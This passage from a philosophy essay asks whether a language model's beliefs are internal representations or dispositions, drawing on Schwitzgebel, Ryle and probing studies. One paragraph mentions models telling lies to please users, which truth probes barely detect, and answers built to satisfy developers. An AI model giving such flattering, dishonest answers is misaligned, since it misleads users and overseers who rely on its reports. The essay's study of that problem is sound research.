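Showing that a representation has no effect under any condition would be hard, because researchers can test only some prompts and a rare one might trigger an effect. In that case, the model would have a disposition that it hardly ever shows, like the Gifford lecturer's idle belief about the land bridge.

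The conditions also can't include rebuilding the model. Engineers could connect any probe to a model's output so that the model asserted whatever the probe detected. If that were enough, any information that could be read from the activations would count as a belief. Ryle distinguishes Doe, who can swim, from Roe, who can't swim but could learn to. A model that needs a few examples in its prompt is like Doe, and one that has to be rebuilt is like Roe.

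### The structure Schwitzgebel asked for

In 2016, Schwitzgebel said he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could tell a parent who believes her daughter is at school that "this architectural structure, this one, is what you have".

Such a discovery would resolve his complaint that cognitive science is too unsettled to support a detailed theory of stored representations. But it wouldn't affect his argument based on what we care about when we ascribe beliefs, so he offered to concede more than his arguments required.

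Schwitzgebel's later superficialism is incompatible with the concession, because it holds that architecture is no part of what belief is. He imagines a creature whose architecture is as similar to ours as possible, but which has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees or to agree that they are hideous. He denies that it believes they are hideous.

Truth probes don't meet even Schwitzgebel's old test, which required the structure that goes with one particular belief. Suppose a model reads a message that says the daughter is at school. A probe may show that the model's activations mark this sentence as true, but the sentence that Paris is in France would get the same mark. The probe also detects the mark while the model is processing the sentence, whereas the parent believes her daughter is at school even when she is thinking about something else.

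The closest equivalent in a model would be whatever in its weights leads it to treat that one sentence as true. Slocum and colleagues tested an editing technique meant to change such weights, but it mostly failed. Researchers therefore can't yet identify any part of a model as its belief that cakes bake at 350°F.

### Revealing dispositions, explaining them, and being the belief

The strongest conclusion from this research is that internal evidence can reveal a model's dispositions. An engineer can use an X-ray to learn that a beam would crack under a heavy load without loading it. Similarly, Yang and Jia could predict from a model's activations whether it would take back its answer. Slocum and colleagues compared implanted facts with genuine knowledge inside the model. Facts they put in the instructions looked different from genuine knowledge, and these were the facts the model gave up under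 pressure. Facts from training documents often looked like genuine knowledge, unless they were absurd. Internal evidence might even help the developers of the weather system, who can't tell an honest answer from one designed to satisfy them. But they would first have to show that their probe works for that kind of dishonesty, and probes that worked well on five kinds of truth barely did better than chance on lies told to please.

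There is also some evidence that internal representations explain dispositions. When a small change to the activations makes a model check its answer and take it back, we learn something about why the model was disposed to do so, beyond the fact that it was. A representationalist can fairly count this as a success, at least for short factual answers in models of moderate size. A dispositionalist can also accept it, by saying that the experiment found part of what causes those dispositions.

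None of the findings shows that a belief is an internal representation. Researchers accept a direction as a representation of belief because it predicts or changes what the model does, and they become doubtful when it doesn't. An experiment could produce a case in which the representation and the full range of dispositions support different conclusions about what the model believes. To show that the belief is the representation, researchers would also need a reason to think the representation settles the question, and an experiment couldn't provide that.

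A representationalist may reply that we sometimes classify things by their inner structure, as when we class dolphins as mammals rather than fish. If researchers found one kind of internal state that explained the dispositions of every believer, human or artificial, it might make sense to classify beliefs by inner structure too. But the truth directions found so far change with the layer, the topic and the wording of the prompt.
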